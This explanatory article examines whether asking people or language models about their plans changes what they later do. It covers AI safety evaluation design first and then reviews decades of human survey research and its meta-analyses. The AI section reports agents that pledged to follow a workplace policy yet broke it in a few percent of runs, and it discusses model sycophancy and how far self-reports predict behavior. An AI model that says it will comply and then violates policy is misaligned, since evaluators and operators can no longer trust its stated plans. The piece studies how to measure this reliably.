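# Does asking a model about its plans change what it then does?

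## What it means for a question to change an action

The question-behavior effect is a change in how often a behavior occurs, caused by asking about it. The term comes from research on people, where a survey question about voting or giving blood can raise the number who go on to do it. The same issue arises with language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Safety evaluators, who test these models for dangerous behavior, ask them what they plan, what they would do in some situation and whether they think they are being tested. The answer often remains in the text the model reads as it works, so the question may change the behavior the evaluators wanted to observe.

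Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment of this kind in *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*. They studied agents, which are language models inside software that lets them carry out a task over several steps. Before showing the agent any task, they asked how it would handle a conflict between policy and pressure to break it. Then, in the same conversation, they gave it a workplace scenario with a list of options, and afterwards challenged its choice. A second model graded the opening answer from 1 to 5 for strength of commitment. All three models they tested scored 4 or 5 in every run, meaning they firmly committed to following the policy. In the standard setup, 2.9% to 6.2% of runs, depending on the model, still ended in a choice that broke the policy.

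The experiment can't show whether the pledge changed what the agent did, because every condition opened with the question. Kang and colleagues varied the persona and memories that the agent received, but they included no unasked arm, meaning runs of the same task without any question about the agent's plans. The models might have complied about 95% of the time anyway. The pledge might have led the agent to comply in some runs where it otherwise wouldn't have, or the mention of pressure alone might have made it more cautious. The study was designed to test whether an agent that keeps its persona and memories still behaves the same way after its operator swaps the underlying model.

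### How an answer becomes an input

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. At each step, the model uses the text available to it, called its context, to compute a probability for every token that could come next. The surrounding software picks one, usually with some randomness, and adds it to the end of the text, and the process repeats. The model's weights, the billions of numbers set by training, stay fixed throughout, so anything specific to one conversation has to reach the model through the context.

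A conversation with a chatbot can be seen as one growing document. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for developers who build on Claude, describes the service as stateless by default, so the developer's program sends the full history with each request, including the model's own replies. OpenAI similarly describes developers continuing a conversation by appending the model's previous output to the next input. Both companies can also store the history on their own servers so that developers don't have to resend it, but the earlier turns still go into the model as input.

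When an agent writes that it will follow the policy, that sentence becomes part of the context the model uses to compute its next action. The sentence can affect that action even if nobody tells the model to be consistent. Like any other sentence in the context, it may shift the probabilities a lot or hardly at all.

Small choices by the experimenter determine what is in the model's context. One of the three models in the pledge experiment writes out its reasoning before it answers, but Kang and colleagues kept only the final response in the history, so the next turn included the pledge without the reasoning behind it. Experimenters can also write the answer themselves, because the earlier "assistant" messages in a request to Claude don't have to come from Claude. Armstrong (2026) did this with 22 open-weight models in *Written Once, Read Differently*. Each pair of conversations was identical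 up to the model's first answer, which Armstrong set to Yes in one and No in the other. Any later difference must therefore come from that one token, regardless of what the model would have answered on its own.

A separate conversation starts without any of this, so a promise made in one conversation can affect the next only through stored text or training. According to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, each session of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, begins with a fresh context. At the start, the software loads files of instructions that people have written and notes that Claude has saved. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists past chats and saved memories among the sources that the app can bring into a new chat. OpenAI may also train its models on chats from personal accounts when the user's settings allow it, so an old answer could in principle affect a later model's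 weights.

Research on models has an advantage here over research on people. Once someone has answered a question about voting, no experimenter can observe what that same person would have done that day without being asked. With a model, a researcher can restart a task from identical text hundreds of times and include the question in half of the runs.

### Match, forecast and change

The effect of asking is a difference between two rates:

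effect = (rate of the action when asked) − (rate of the action when not asked)

Everything else about the task has to stay the same. The formula uses rates because the output is partly random, so a single run that goes badly after a question might have gone badly without one. The result can be negative, as when asking about a policy makes violations rarer. It can also be zero even when the question has large effects, if increases on some tasks cancel out decreases on others.

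People who ask whether a model "does what it says" may mean any of three things. *Consistency* is whether the answer matches the action that follows it. *Validity* is whether the answer predicts what the model does when nobody asks. *Reactivity* is any change that a measurement causes in the thing measured, which here means that asking changed the action. The term "reactivity" comes from research on people. *Reducing bias in trials due to reactions to measurement* (French, Miles and colleagues, 2021) applies it to medical trials, where measuring participants can change their behavior, their emotions and what they report about themselves. Measurements other than questions can also cause reactivity. For example, people who wear a pedometer and can read their step count tend to walk more. The review behind the paper's recommendations tested for reactivity by comparing people who had been measured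 with people who had not.

The three can differ widely, as an invented example shows. An agent is close to a deadline and could skip a required check. In 100 runs, the researcher first asks what it will do. The agent says it will skip the check in 60 of them and that it won't in the other 40, and it does what it said every time. In another 100 runs nobody asks, and the agent skips the check in 30.

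Consistency is perfect, so a researcher who saw only the asked runs might conclude that the model predicts its own actions very well. But the answers predict a rate of 60%, and the rate when the model isn't asked is 30%, so they are 30 points too high as a forecast of its unasked behavior. Asking also raises the rate by 30 points. The forecast error equals the effect of asking because, when every action matches its answer, the predicted rate is the same as the rate in the asked runs. When some answers don't match their actions, the error and the effect can differ.

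| Per 100 runs | Answers "I will" | Cuts the corner, asked | Cuts the corner, unasked | Answers that match | Forecast error | Effect of asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 60 | 60 | 30 | 100 | 30 | +30 |
| Asking changes nothing | 60 | 60 | 60 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Asking spoils a good forecast | 30 | 60 | 30 | 70 | 0 | +30 |
| Kang and colleagues | 0 | 3 to 6 | not run | 94 to 97 | unknown | unknown |

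Only the unasked column distinguishes the top two rows. In the "spoils a good forecast" row, the agent cuts the corner every time it said it would and also in 30 runs where it said it wouldn't. A consistency test would give this agent a lower score, even though its answers exactly describe how it behaves when it isn't asked. The pledge experiment can fill in only the consistency part of its row.

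Differences between rates are hard to compare near 0% and 100%, since a model that already complies 97% of the time can improve by at most 3 points. The log-odds of an action are the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability that it happens to the probability that it doesn't, so 50% becomes 0 and 100% becomes infinity. In log-odds, the invented jump from 30% to 60% is 1.25, and a rise from 97% to 99% is nearly as large, at 1.12. Armstrong uses log-odds for this kind of comparison, calculating them directly from the probabilities that the model assigns to Yes and No, so a shift is visible even when the most likely answer stays the same.

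### Where the question goes

Evaluators can put a self-report question (one about the model's own plans, states or likely behavior) in four places. Where they put it largely determines which of the three properties they can measure.

The question can come before the action in the same session, as in the pledge experiment. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models this way on four tasks in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*. They gave each model questionnaire items about a specific behavior, such as whether it intended to flip cards carefully in a risky card game, and then ran the task in the same thread. The questionnaire gave no hint that a task would follow, and the task didn't refer to the questionnaire. They still concluded that such questions are "not neutral", because models that had to evaluate a policy tended to adopt it. Asking first is a good way to measure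 consistency but a poor way to measure validity, because every recorded action comes after a question.

A researcher can instead ask in a branch, by copying the conversation at some point, putting the question in the copy, recording the answer and discarding the copy. *Context Branching for LLM Conversations* (2025) tests a similar tool for developers, who can save a checkpoint, explore an alternative on a side branch and return to a main thread that contains none of that exploration. Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, used branches to have eight models rate states such as happiness and focus from 0 to 9 after every reply in ten-turn conversations. Neither the questions nor the ratings entered the main conversations. This method would be close to ideal for studying actions, because the model answers from the exact situation in which it then acts, and it acts without having seen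 the question.

Asking in a branch leaves the original run unchanged, but the question can still affect the answer. Martorell and Bianchi also used activation probes, simple classifiers or directions that read a property from a model's internal activations without asking it anything. Readings at the start of the model's answer to the rating question differed by a median of 3.1 standard deviations from readings at the start of its reply to the ordinary next message. A question about the length of the previous reply, which doesn't mention inner states, moved the reading just as far. These internal readings can't show that asking would change what a model does. They do show why a comparison without the question matters, because the shift couldn't have been detected without the reading from the ordinary turn.

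A separate-session test asks the question in one conversation and measures the behavior in another, with no text passing between them. *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (2026) has models state their own safety policies, then sends them requests under a two-sentence instruction that tells them only to be helpful and respond. The instruction is minimal so that the test captures the models' ordinary behavior, with no stated rules in view for them to obey. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) applies the idea to forecasts. It describes two situations to a model, asks in which one it would be more likely to take some action, and checks the answer against behavior measured separately. The weakness is that the model answers from a description, so a forecast may fail because the description left out whatever drives the behavior.

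Kocielnik and colleagues compared the correlation between stated intention and behavior when both were measured in a shared thread and when they were measured in separate ones. A correlation ranges from −1 to +1. It is positive when two quantities tend to rise and fall together, negative when one tends to fall as the other rises, and 0 when they have no linear relationship. On a test of sycophancy, the tendency to go along with other people's opinions, the correlation was +0.47 in a shared thread and −0.07 in separate ones, the latter indistinguishable from zero. On an honesty task, it fell only from +0.67 to +0.53.

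The sycophancy result is what we would expect if the visible answers were shaping the behavior, but it doesn't yet establish an effect as the formula defines it. A correlation describes which runs tend to be sycophantic, but the overall share of sycophantic replies could be the same in both kinds of session, even if different runs were sycophantic in each.

Finally, the question can come after the action. It can't change that action, but it may influence what the model does next in the same session. Martorell and Bianchi included such a question, asking how the model had felt while writing its last response. Answers about actions are harder to interpret because the finished action is already in the context, so a correct account may show only that the model can read the transcript.

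Some researchers think that asking people about their plans changes what they do, while others think the effect is small or partly an artefact of the studies' methods. For models, some evidence suggests that their own answers influence what they do next, while other evidence suggests that what they say has little effect on what they do. Researchers also disagree about whether a model's self-predictions are evidence about its behavior at all. When answers and actions do match, the match may come from the question, the written answer, or a shared cause such as training that shaped both. This matters to evaluators because their results would hold if a shared cause produced the match, but not if the question or the written answer did.

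## The case that asking people about their plans changes what they do

People tend to predict that they will behave better than they do. In 1980 the psychologist Steven Sherman published experiments suggesting that such errors partly correct themselves. As Greenwald, Carnot and colleagues recount in *Increasing Voting Behavior by Asking People if They Expect to Vote* (1987), Sherman asked people to predict whether they would agree to spend three hours collecting money for the American Cancer Society. Nearly half said they would. When they later received the request, 31% agreed.

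A comparison group got the same request without first being asked for a prediction, and only 4% of them agreed. The predictions were therefore about 44 points too high as a forecast of what people do when nobody has asked them to predict. Asking for a prediction raised the rate of agreement by 27 points, which removed more than half of that error. Sherman called errors like this "self-erasing".

In his other two experiments, Sherman made requests that people might prefer to refuse: to sing the US national anthem over the telephone, and to write an essay in favor of a view they didn't hold. About two thirds of those who hadn't made a prediction said yes to each. Most of those who predicted first expected to refuse, and most of them did. So the question moved each group towards the rate it had predicted, rather than simply making people more agreeable.

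In *Social Influence by Requesting Self-Prophecy*, Spangenberg and Greenwald (1999) collected the results of these experiments and the ones that followed. They called this version of the question-behavior effect "self-prophecy."

| Action | People | Predicted they would | Did, asked | Did, unasked | Effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agree to collect for charity | 91 | 48% | 31% | 4% | +27 |
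| Agree to sing by telephone | 52 | 44% | 42% | 68% | −26 |
| Agree to write the essay | 36 | 29% | 33% | 67% | −34 |
| Register to vote | 46 | 71% | 21% | 9% | +12 |
| Vote for president, 1984 | 56 | 100% | 87% | 62% | +25 |
| Vote in a close Senate race | 1,139 | 100% | 86% | 87% | −1 |
| Vote in a state primary | 346 | 83% | 44% | 35% | +9 |
| Pledge money to a university | 390 | 53% | 46% | 46% | 0 |
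| Use a health club within days | 142 | 61% | 14% | 7% | +7 |
| Resist cheating on a quiz | 81 | 59% | 51% | 29% | +22 |

Most of these samples are small, and the two largest show no effect. Spangenberg and Greenwald offered an explanation for each. In the Senate race, 87% of people who weren't asked the question voted, so asking it could not raise turnout much. In the fundraising study, the person asking for a prediction came from the university that wanted the money, and alumni seem to have taken the question as an attempt to manipulate them.

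The best-known positive result is the 1984 voting experiment. Greenwald and his students telephoned undergraduates at Ohio State University on the eve of the presidential election. They first asked all 60 participants where their polling place was and when it was open, and told anyone who didn't know. The caller then drew a slip of paper to decide whether to ask one more question: "Do you expect that you will vote or not?" All 32 people who were asked said they would, and the caller asked for their main reason. According to official records, 87% of them voted, compared with 62% of the rest. These figures exclude four people who said they had voted elsewhere, because the researchers couldn't check their claims.

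Because the draw came so late in the call, neither the call nor the reminder about polling hours can explain the gap. But the design can't separate the effect of making a prediction from the effect of being asked for a reason. In groups of about 30, a gap of 25 points is also only seven or eight people. A later experiment with the same procedure and nearly ten times as many participants didn't reproduce the gap.

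Market researchers, who ask people about future purchases to forecast sales, have studied the same issue with much larger samples. *Does Measuring Intent Change Behavior* (Morwitz, Johnson and Schmittlein, 1993) examined whether those surveys were changing the sales. Its data on cars came from a nationally representative sample of more than 40,000 people. *When Questions Change Behavior* (Levav and Fitzsimons, 2006) reports that, in that study, a single question about purchase intent raised car purchases over the next six months by more than 35%, compared with people who weren't asked.

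The 35% is a relative increase. If 3 in every 100 people would have bought a car anyway, about 4 in 100 buy one after the question, which would appear as +1 in the last column of the table. The result is striking because buying a car takes much more effort than saying yes on the telephone, and people did it months after the survey, with no experimenter waiting to see whether they would.

### How large the effect is

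*The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior* (Wood, Conner and colleagues, 2015) pooled 116 published tests covering almost 55,000 people. Each test compared people who had answered a question about their intentions or future behavior with people who had answered no question or an unrelated one. The average effect was d = 0.24, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.18 to 0.30.

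The statistic d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. At 0.24, the groups overlap heavily. If you drew one person at random from each, the one who had answered the question would show more of the behavior about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if the question had no effect. For a yes-or-no action, the standard conversion makes a d of 0.24 equal to about 0.44 in log-odds, which would raise a rate of 50% to 61%, or a rate of 10% to 15%. Most people do what they would have done anyway, but the difference would be very valuable to a campaign or a health service.

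Three other research teams have pooled the same literature under somewhat different rules. *A Meta-Analytic Synthesis of the Question-Behavior Effect* (Spangenberg, Kareklas and colleagues, 2016) included unpublished studies, and its 104 studies cover more than two million people. *The question-behaviour effect* (Wilding, Conner, Sandberg and colleagues, 2016) focused on how an experiment's quality affects its result. *Asking attitude, intention and prediction questions as a social influence technique*, a discussion paper by Van Steen, Joinson and Carruthers, required random assignment and also included questions about attitudes. The last column of the table applies the same conversion to each estimate. For Spangenberg and colleagues, who report a correlation, the conversion starts from the equivalent d of about 0.28.

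| Meta-analysis | Tests | Pooled effect (95% interval) | Would turn 50% into |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wood and colleagues | 116 | d = 0.24 (0.18 to 0.30) | 61% |
| Spangenberg and colleagues | 104 | r = 0.137 (0.115 to 0.158) | 62% |
| Van Steen and colleagues | 55 | d = 0.26 (0.18 to 0.34) | 62% |
| Wilding and colleagues | 94 | g = 0.14 (0.11 to 0.18) | 56% |

The teams drew on many of the same experiments, so the agreement among their four estimates is weaker evidence than four independent results would be. Spangenberg and colleagues also counted some outcomes that fall short of action, such as stating an intention to give to charity or signing a written pledge. The lowest estimate comes from the team that examined study quality most closely, and Wilding and colleagues found smaller effects in the more carefully controlled experiments. Still, all four intervals exclude zero.

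Individual results vary far more than chance would produce, so both large teams looked for study features that go with a bigger or smaller effect, called moderators. Wood and colleagues found an average d of 0.38 in laboratories and 0.17 in the field, and of 0.31 among students and 0.12 among other people. The average was 0.29 for questions asking for a prediction ("will you?") and 0.12 for questions about intentions ("do you intend to?"), and the latter was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The effect was also larger when the action was easy and socially desirable, and when people could act soon after the question.

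These features tend to occur together, so they are hard to interpret separately. Researchers measured behavior immediately after the question in 91% of laboratory tests but only 4% of field tests, and all the studies using pure intention questions took place in the field. When Wood and colleagues entered the moderators into one model, only three independently predicted the size of the effect: how desirable and free of risk the action was, how difficult it was, and whether the participants were students. The difficulty result came almost entirely from the easiest actions, where the effect was medium-sized, compared with small effects at every other level of difficulty.

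People asked about their plans might only *report* behaving better. Wood and colleagues found no sign of this. The average effect was 0.25 in tests with objective measures, such as medical records, and 0.19 in tests relying on self-reports. Spangenberg and colleagues found the reverse, with a correlation of 0.175 for self-reported behavior and 0.116 for observed behavior, but the effect on observed behavior was still clearly above zero. Neither team found that people change to look good to the person asking. Wood and colleagues found no difference between questions asked in person or by telephone and those asked on paper or a screen. In Spangenberg and colleagues' analysis, relatively anonymous computer surveys had the largest effect.

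### Four explanations

Suppose a caller asks someone on Monday whether she will vote on Tuesday. She says yes, and she votes, though she would have stayed at home without the call. Researchers have proposed four main explanations of how the call led her to vote.

According to the *attitude accessibility* account, the question brings her favorable view of voting to mind, which makes that view easier to recall on Tuesday. Opinions that come to mind easily have more influence on what people do. The account therefore predicts that a question will push people towards what they already like and away from what they already dislike.

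Morwitz and Fitzsimons, in *The Mere-Measurement Effect* (2004), tested that prediction with Canadian candy bars, which their American students had never seen. The students read ratings of five brands and then wrote a sentence or two explaining their feelings about one of them, either the generally liked Caramilk or the generally disliked Coffee Crisp. Some were then asked how likely they would be to try a Canadian candy bar, with no brand named. At the end, everyone chose a bar to take home. Among students who had written about Caramilk, 54% of those asked the question chose it, compared with 30% of those not asked. Among students who had written about Coffee Crisp, 3% of those asked chose it, compared with 16% of those not asked.

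So the same question made one choice more likely and another less likely. To check whether the question merely brought a brand's name to mind, Morwitz and Fitzsimons mentioned a neutral brand in an article beforehand, but this did not make people choose that brand more often. In a further experiment, students who had answered the general question took about two thirds of a second to judge the target brand good or bad, while the others took two seconds or more.

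*Cognitive dissonance* is the discomfort people feel when their beliefs or actions don't fit together. On this account, the question reminds the voter that she ought to vote and also that she has skipped elections before. Voting relieves the discomfort. UC Irvine's *Will you cast a presidential ballot on Nov. 8?* (2016) describes another way to relieve it, which is to persuade oneself that voting isn't very important. The account predicts large effects for actions people feel they strongly ought to take, especially among people who have fallen short before, and that asking about bad behavior will reduce that behavior.

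Sherman himself suggested that the effect comes from *mental simulation*. To answer the caller, the voter imagines going to the polls, and the imagined script comes back to her on election day. Levav and Fitzsimons proposed that people also notice how easy the scene was to imagine and take that ease as a sign that it will happen. If so, asking should have the largest effect on actions that are easy to imagine. They asked some executive MBA students how likely they were to floss over the next two weeks, and asked others how likely a classmate was to do so. Those asked about themselves later reported flossing 6.3 times, compared with 4.2 for those asked about a classmate and 4.1 for a comparison group asked about reading.

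Questions about oneself and questions about a classmate differ in more than how easy they are, so Levav and Fitzsimons ran another experiment in which every question was about the student's own habits. Students asked about flossing 7 or 21 times in the coming week, frequencies that fit a daily habit, later reported flossing 5.4 times, while those asked about a more awkward 2 or 8 times reported 1.9. The researchers counted this against a simple attitude account, because the extra thought needed to answer the awkward question should have brought students' attitudes to mind at least as strongly.

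On the *processing fluency* account, the voter finds Tuesday's choice easier because she already worked through it on Monday, and she mistakes that ease for an inclination to vote. The account predicts that a question works best when it closely matches the later choice. Spangenberg and colleagues describe a test by Janiszewski and Chandon (2007) using unfamiliar ice cream brands. A question about one new brand changed later behavior, but questions about two new brands, or about ice cream in general, did not.

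Wood and colleagues tried to test all four accounts across their 116 results and found little support for any. They rated how favorable the participants in each study probably felt about the action and multiplied this by the share who had answered the questionnaire. Higher scores went with slightly larger effects, as attitude accessibility predicts, but the score explained less than 0.1% of the variation between studies and no longer predicted effect size once the other moderators were in the model. The researchers also rated how uncomfortable people would feel about breaking their predictions, and found no detectable relation to effect size. Questions that fit people's attitudes, which the researchers treated as easier to imagine, had smaller effects, the opposite of what mental simulation predicts. A closer match between question and action made no difference, contrary to the fluency account.

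This is weak evidence against the mechanisms, because hardly any of the original experiments had measured them. Too few had timed people's responses for Wood and colleagues to pool that evidence on attitudes, and most research on dissonance had inferred the discomfort without measuring it. The team instead rated what a typical participant in each study would probably have thought or felt. A process could also have a strong effect within individual experiments without showing up in comparisons between them, particularly if different processes operate in different studies.

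The comparisons also conflict. Wood and colleagues found larger effects for consumer choices than for helping others, and took this as evidence against dissonance, since few people feel guilty about not buying something. Spangenberg and colleagues found that consumer behavior was the least affected category and actions for one's own welfare the most affected, and took this as evidence for dissonance. They also scored four families of theories on their predictions. Consistency theories, which include dissonance, got 7 of 12 right, attitude theories 2 of 8 and fluency theories 2 of 7. Theories in which the question creates an intention that stays active until the person carries it out got 5 of 10. Spangenberg had helped originate the dissonance account, and the team calls the scores only a rough indicator because some predictions follow less firmly from the theories than others. All four families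 wrongly predicted that a closer match between question and behavior would strengthen the effect.

In 1998, Robert Cialdini and Melanie Trost suggested a simpler explanation, that a voter who has said yes wants to act consistently with her answer. Spangenberg and colleagues cite one test of this idea, which found no support for it, so the evidence for the effect remains stronger than the evidence for any explanation of it.

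### Questions about vices, and other ways to backfire

Asking people about bad behavior often reduces it, as the quiz in the first table did. In another example, Levav and Fitzsimons surveyed 99 undergraduates about consumption and, about an hour later, offered them a choice between chocolate-chip cookies and rice cakes. In the comparison group, whose survey asked about orange drinks, 92% took the cookies. This fell to 65% among those who rated how likely they were to eat fatty food in the coming week, and to 38% among those who rated how likely they were to *avoid* it. Among those asked about *not eating* fatty food, 68% took the cookies, no improvement on asking about eating it. Levav and Fitzsimons think people find it hard to picture a "not", so they drop it and imagine eating the food.

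Other experiments found the opposite effect. Spangenberg and colleagues describe work by Gavan Fitzsimons, Joseph Nunes and Patti Williams in which people who had answered questions about vices such as skipping class and drinking then did more of them than a comparison group. A study by Williams, Lauren Block and Fitzsimons found the same for illegal drug use. The proposed explanation is that people both disapprove of these things and want to do them, and the question may bring the desire to mind along with the disapproval, or instead of it. These results are hard to explain with the dissonance account, under which a reminder of the norm should make people behave better.

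Across 18 tests on risky or undesirable behavior, Wood and colleagues found an average effect of −0.05, with an interval from −0.23 to 0.13, where a negative number means the question reduced the behavior. They take this as some reassurance for researchers who worry that surveys about drugs or drinking do harm. The reassurance is only partial, because the 18 results vary much more than chance would explain. Some questions could easily have reduced the behavior while others increased it, leaving an average near zero.

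Asking about something worthwhile can also fail if the question feels like pressure. Studies that also asked people how much they would regret not acting had an average effect of 0.08, compared with 0.26 for the rest. Wood and colleagues suggest that participants resented the hint that they should act. Repeating a question can also reverse its effect. Morwitz and colleagues found that asking once about a purchase raised buying, while asking repeatedly lowered it among people who had little intention of buying. They had expected this because they thought each repetition pushes people further in the direction they already lean.

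### Asking for a plan

People can answer "Will you vote?" with a one-word prediction, but to answer "What time will you vote, and where will you be coming from?" they have to work out how they will do it. Psychologists call the result an *implementation intention*, a plan that ties an action to a situation, such as "when I leave work at five, I'll stop at the polling station". Being in that situation is then supposed to bring the action to mind without further deliberation. Wood and colleagues excluded planning exercises from their 116 tests, so the pooled d of 0.24 estimates the effect of the simpler kind of question.

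Nickerson and Rogers compared questions about intentions with questions about plans before Pennsylvania's 2008 Democratic presidential primary (*Do You Have a Voting Plan?*, 2010). They randomly assigned 287,228 registered Democrats, most of them to get no call and the rest to get one of three calls in the last three days before the vote. The first call reminded people of the election and their duty to vote. The second also asked whether they intended to vote. The third added three questions about their plans: when they would go to the polls, where they would be coming from and what they would be doing just beforehand. Official records showed who had voted.

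Callers reached only about a quarter of the people on their lists, so the raw differences in turnout understate the effect of a completed call. The three right-hand columns correct for this by estimating the change in turnout, in percentage points, among people who took the call.

| Call | Turnout, whole group | All households | One eligible voter | Two or three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.9% | | | |
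| Reminder | 42.8% | −0.2 | −0.7 | +0.3 |
| Reminder, "will you?" | 43.4% | +2.0 | +1.1 | +3.0 |
| Reminder, "will you?", plan | 43.8% | +4.1 | +9.1 | −1.5 |

Nickerson and Rogers concluded that making a plan to vote raises turnout and that predicting whether one will vote does so marginally at best, but their overall figures are less decisive. The estimated increase was 2.0 points for the "will you?" call and 4.1 for the planning call, with standard errors, which indicate how far an estimate could be off by chance, of 1.5 and 1.7 points. The planning call clearly beat no call at all, but the difference between the two calls could easily be noise, and Nickerson and Rogers acknowledge that the data can't separate the effect of the plan from that of the prediction.

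The evidence that planning questions raise turnout comes mainly from people who were the only eligible voter in their household. Among them, the planning call raised turnout by 9.1 percentage points and the prediction call by 1.1, with standard errors just over 2. Nickerson and Rogers hadn't expected this difference between households, which is a reason for caution. But they found some support for one explanation, that people who lived with other voters had already made a plan, perhaps while discussing who would drive and who would watch the children. These people were less likely to answer "don't know" to the planning questions.

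## The case that the effect in people is small or partly an artefact

In 2000, three researchers reran the 1984 voting experiment with many more people. Their paper, *Self-prophecy effects and voter turnout* (Gerber, Orlich and Smith, 2003), reported no evidence that asking people to predict whether they will vote raises turnout. According to *Self-Prophecy Effects and Voter Turnout in the United States*, a summary by J-PAL, a research center that promotes randomized trials, callers telephoned 1,160 registered Democrats and Republicans in a New England town in the two days before a presidential primary. As in 1984, they first made sure that people knew where and when to vote. They then drew a card to decide whether to ask for a prediction, for the most important reason for voting, for both, or for neither. Turnout didn't differ significantly between the four groups, so neither the prediction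 nor the reason, which the original experiment had combined, seemed to matter.

The replication had about 290 people per group if the cards came out evenly, compared with about 30 in 1984. The original gap of 25 points was imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 3 to 47 points. The replication was large enough to rule out an effect of 25 points, but it could easily have missed an effect of 5 points.

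Gerber and colleagues found no effect at any level of past voting, which they measured using turnout records from five earlier general elections. They ran this check because they suggested that results might differ between studies if the participants did. The original participants were undergraduates, and Greenwald, Klinger and colleagues (1988), in *The Self-Prophecy Effect*, had already found no effect among people who rarely voted, so a question may only influence people who vote some of the time. Wilding and colleagues later pooled eight voting tests and found an average effect of g = 0.06 (interval −0.03 to 0.16), where g is d with a correction for small samples.

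### How selective publication inflates an average

Suppose asking a question has a true effect of d = 0.1, and many teams test it with 30 people in each group. Their results will vary widely, but only about 6 in 100 will exceed about 0.5, the threshold for a statistically significant increase. If journals publish only those, the published average will be about 0.6, six times the true effect, even if every team was honest and competent. With 3,000 people per group, nearly every experiment would detect the effect, and the published average would be close to 0.1.

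Null results on this effect are unusually easy to leave unreported, because researchers often compare asking with not asking as a side test within a larger study, and readers don't expect to hear about a side test that found nothing. Rodrigues, French and Sniehotta (2016) raised this concern in a commentary on the meta-analysis by Wood and colleagues.

Selective publication makes small published studies show larger effects than big ones, and Egger's test checks for that pattern. Another method, trim and fill, estimates how many studies are missing, adds imaginary ones to make the results symmetrical, and recalculates the average.

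| Meta-analysis | Average | Egger's test | Studies added | Adjusted average (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wood and colleagues | 0.24 | p < .01 | 18 | 0.15 (0.08 to 0.21) |
| Wilding and colleagues | 0.14 | p < .001 | 20 | 0.08 (0.04 to 0.12) |

Wood and colleagues called the influence of publication bias modest because the effect was still small, positive and distinguishable from zero after adjustment. However, the adjustment reduced the effect by more than a third. They searched only published work, partly because unpublished reports often lack the details they needed.

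Spangenberg and colleagues included unpublished studies, and the average effect in these was no lower than in the published ones, which is some evidence against severe bias. But the unpublished studies came from few sources. Of the four items they list as unpublished, one is a doctoral dissertation, one is the 1988 manuscript by Greenwald's group, and two have authors from the meta-analysis team. A null result that another laboratory had abandoned would have been much harder to find.

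Small studies might also have larger effects because of their design. Many are laboratory experiments on students who act minutes after the question, when most theories predict the strongest effect. If this explains the larger effects, trim and fill would correct for studies that never existed. Neither method can separate this explanation from publication bias, so the best check is a set of studies that researchers committed to reporting before they saw the results.

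### Trials with plans fixed in advance

Researchers preregister a trial by publicly recording, before they have results, what they will measure. *Asking questions changes health-related behavior* (Miles, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2020) updated a 2015 review of randomized health trials, largely because several big preregistered trials had since appeared. Only one of the 41 studies in the older review had been preregistered. The update added ten trials with 66,644 participants, more than the 37,452 in the 33 trials used for the earlier pooled estimate.

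| Behavior | People | Preregistered | Risk of bias (0 to 14) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowel cancer screening, UK | 39,538 | yes | 1 |
| Attending a health check, UK | 8,083 | yes | 0 |
| Flu vaccination, UK | 6,845 | no | 4 |
| Drinking, Swedish students | 5,263 | yes | 0 |
| Organ donor registration, UK | 4,638 | yes | 1 |
| Several health habits, international | 1,022 | no | 5 |
| Sexual behavior, US clinic patients | 830 | yes | 9 |
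| Sexual behavior, US women aged 18 to 20 | 186 | no | 9 |
| Snack choice, UK students | 127 | no | 12 |
| Drinking, US students | 112 | no | 7 |

Across all 43 trials, the average standardized difference, which can be read like d, was 0.06 (interval 0.02 to 0.09). The average for the older trials alone was 0.09. An effect of 0.06 would raise a rate of 50% to about 53%. Smaller trials again showed larger effects (Egger's test, p = 0.02).

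The six preregistered trials found an average effect of −0.02 (interval −0.07 to 0.04), while the other 37 found an average of 0.09 (0.05 to 0.13). Selective publication would produce this pattern, which is the sceptics' strongest single piece of evidence.

Miles and colleagues also scored each trial for flaws such as poor randomization, missing data and participants who knew which group they were in. Trials with a low risk of bias averaged an effect of 0.07 and the rest 0.03, so poor methods don't seem to explain the effect. But the team could only score published trials, and at most 5 of the 22 low-risk trials were preregistered, so this result doesn't rule out bias from missing studies. The team concluded that the effect is a "genuine phenomenon albeit small and inconsistently found", but accepted that it might be an artefact of publication bias. Three of the four authors had also written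 the sceptical commentary on Wood and colleagues.

Defenders of the effect can fairly object to the choice of behaviors. Three of the six preregistered trials were about drinking or sexual behavior, and earlier reviews had found little average effect on risky behavior. The trials on cancer screening and organ donation included questions about anticipated regret, which Wood and colleagues had linked to weaker effects. Only the health-check trial asked about a clearly desirable action without mentioning regret. The six results also varied much more than chance would explain. The trials are good evidence against a general effect of health questionnaires, but they only weakly test whether a single "will you?" question affects behavior that is easy and worthwhile.

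### The dispute over the Wood meta-analysis

Wood and colleagues reported an average effect of 0.29 for health behavior, over three times the 0.09 in the 2015 review by Rodrigues and colleagues. Rodrigues, French and Sniehotta tried to explain the gap in their commentary.

The critics pointed out that Wood and colleagues had included studies that didn't assign people to groups at random, so the groups might have differed from the start. The two teams had also sorted behaviors differently, with Wood and colleagues counting giving blood as helping others and the 2015 review counting it as health behavior. When the critics re-sorted their own trials to match the Wood categories, the average effect on health behavior rose to 0.14, while the effect was 0.05 for helping others and almost exactly zero for risky behavior. The order was the same as in the Wood analysis, but the effects on health and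 helping others were at most half as large.

The critics also objected that Wood and colleagues hadn't formally assessed the risk of bias in each study. Their main worries were that researchers had reported only the outcomes that showed an effect, that participants knew which group they were in, and that more people dropped out of one group than the other. They also disagreed about what the moderators meant. Wood and colleagues had described the effect as potentially "hugely valuable" for public health, but the critics replied that if it is largest among students in laboratories, it may matter more as a source of error in research.

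The commentary ended with the question of whether a questionnaire changes behavior more than a simple reminder does. A form about cancer screening also reminds people that they are due for screening, so comparing it with no form at all can't separate the effect of the questions from that of the reminder. Nickerson and Rogers included a plain reminder in their Pennsylvania voting study. Among people who took the call, turnout was about 2 percentage points higher for those asked whether they would vote than for those only reminded, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

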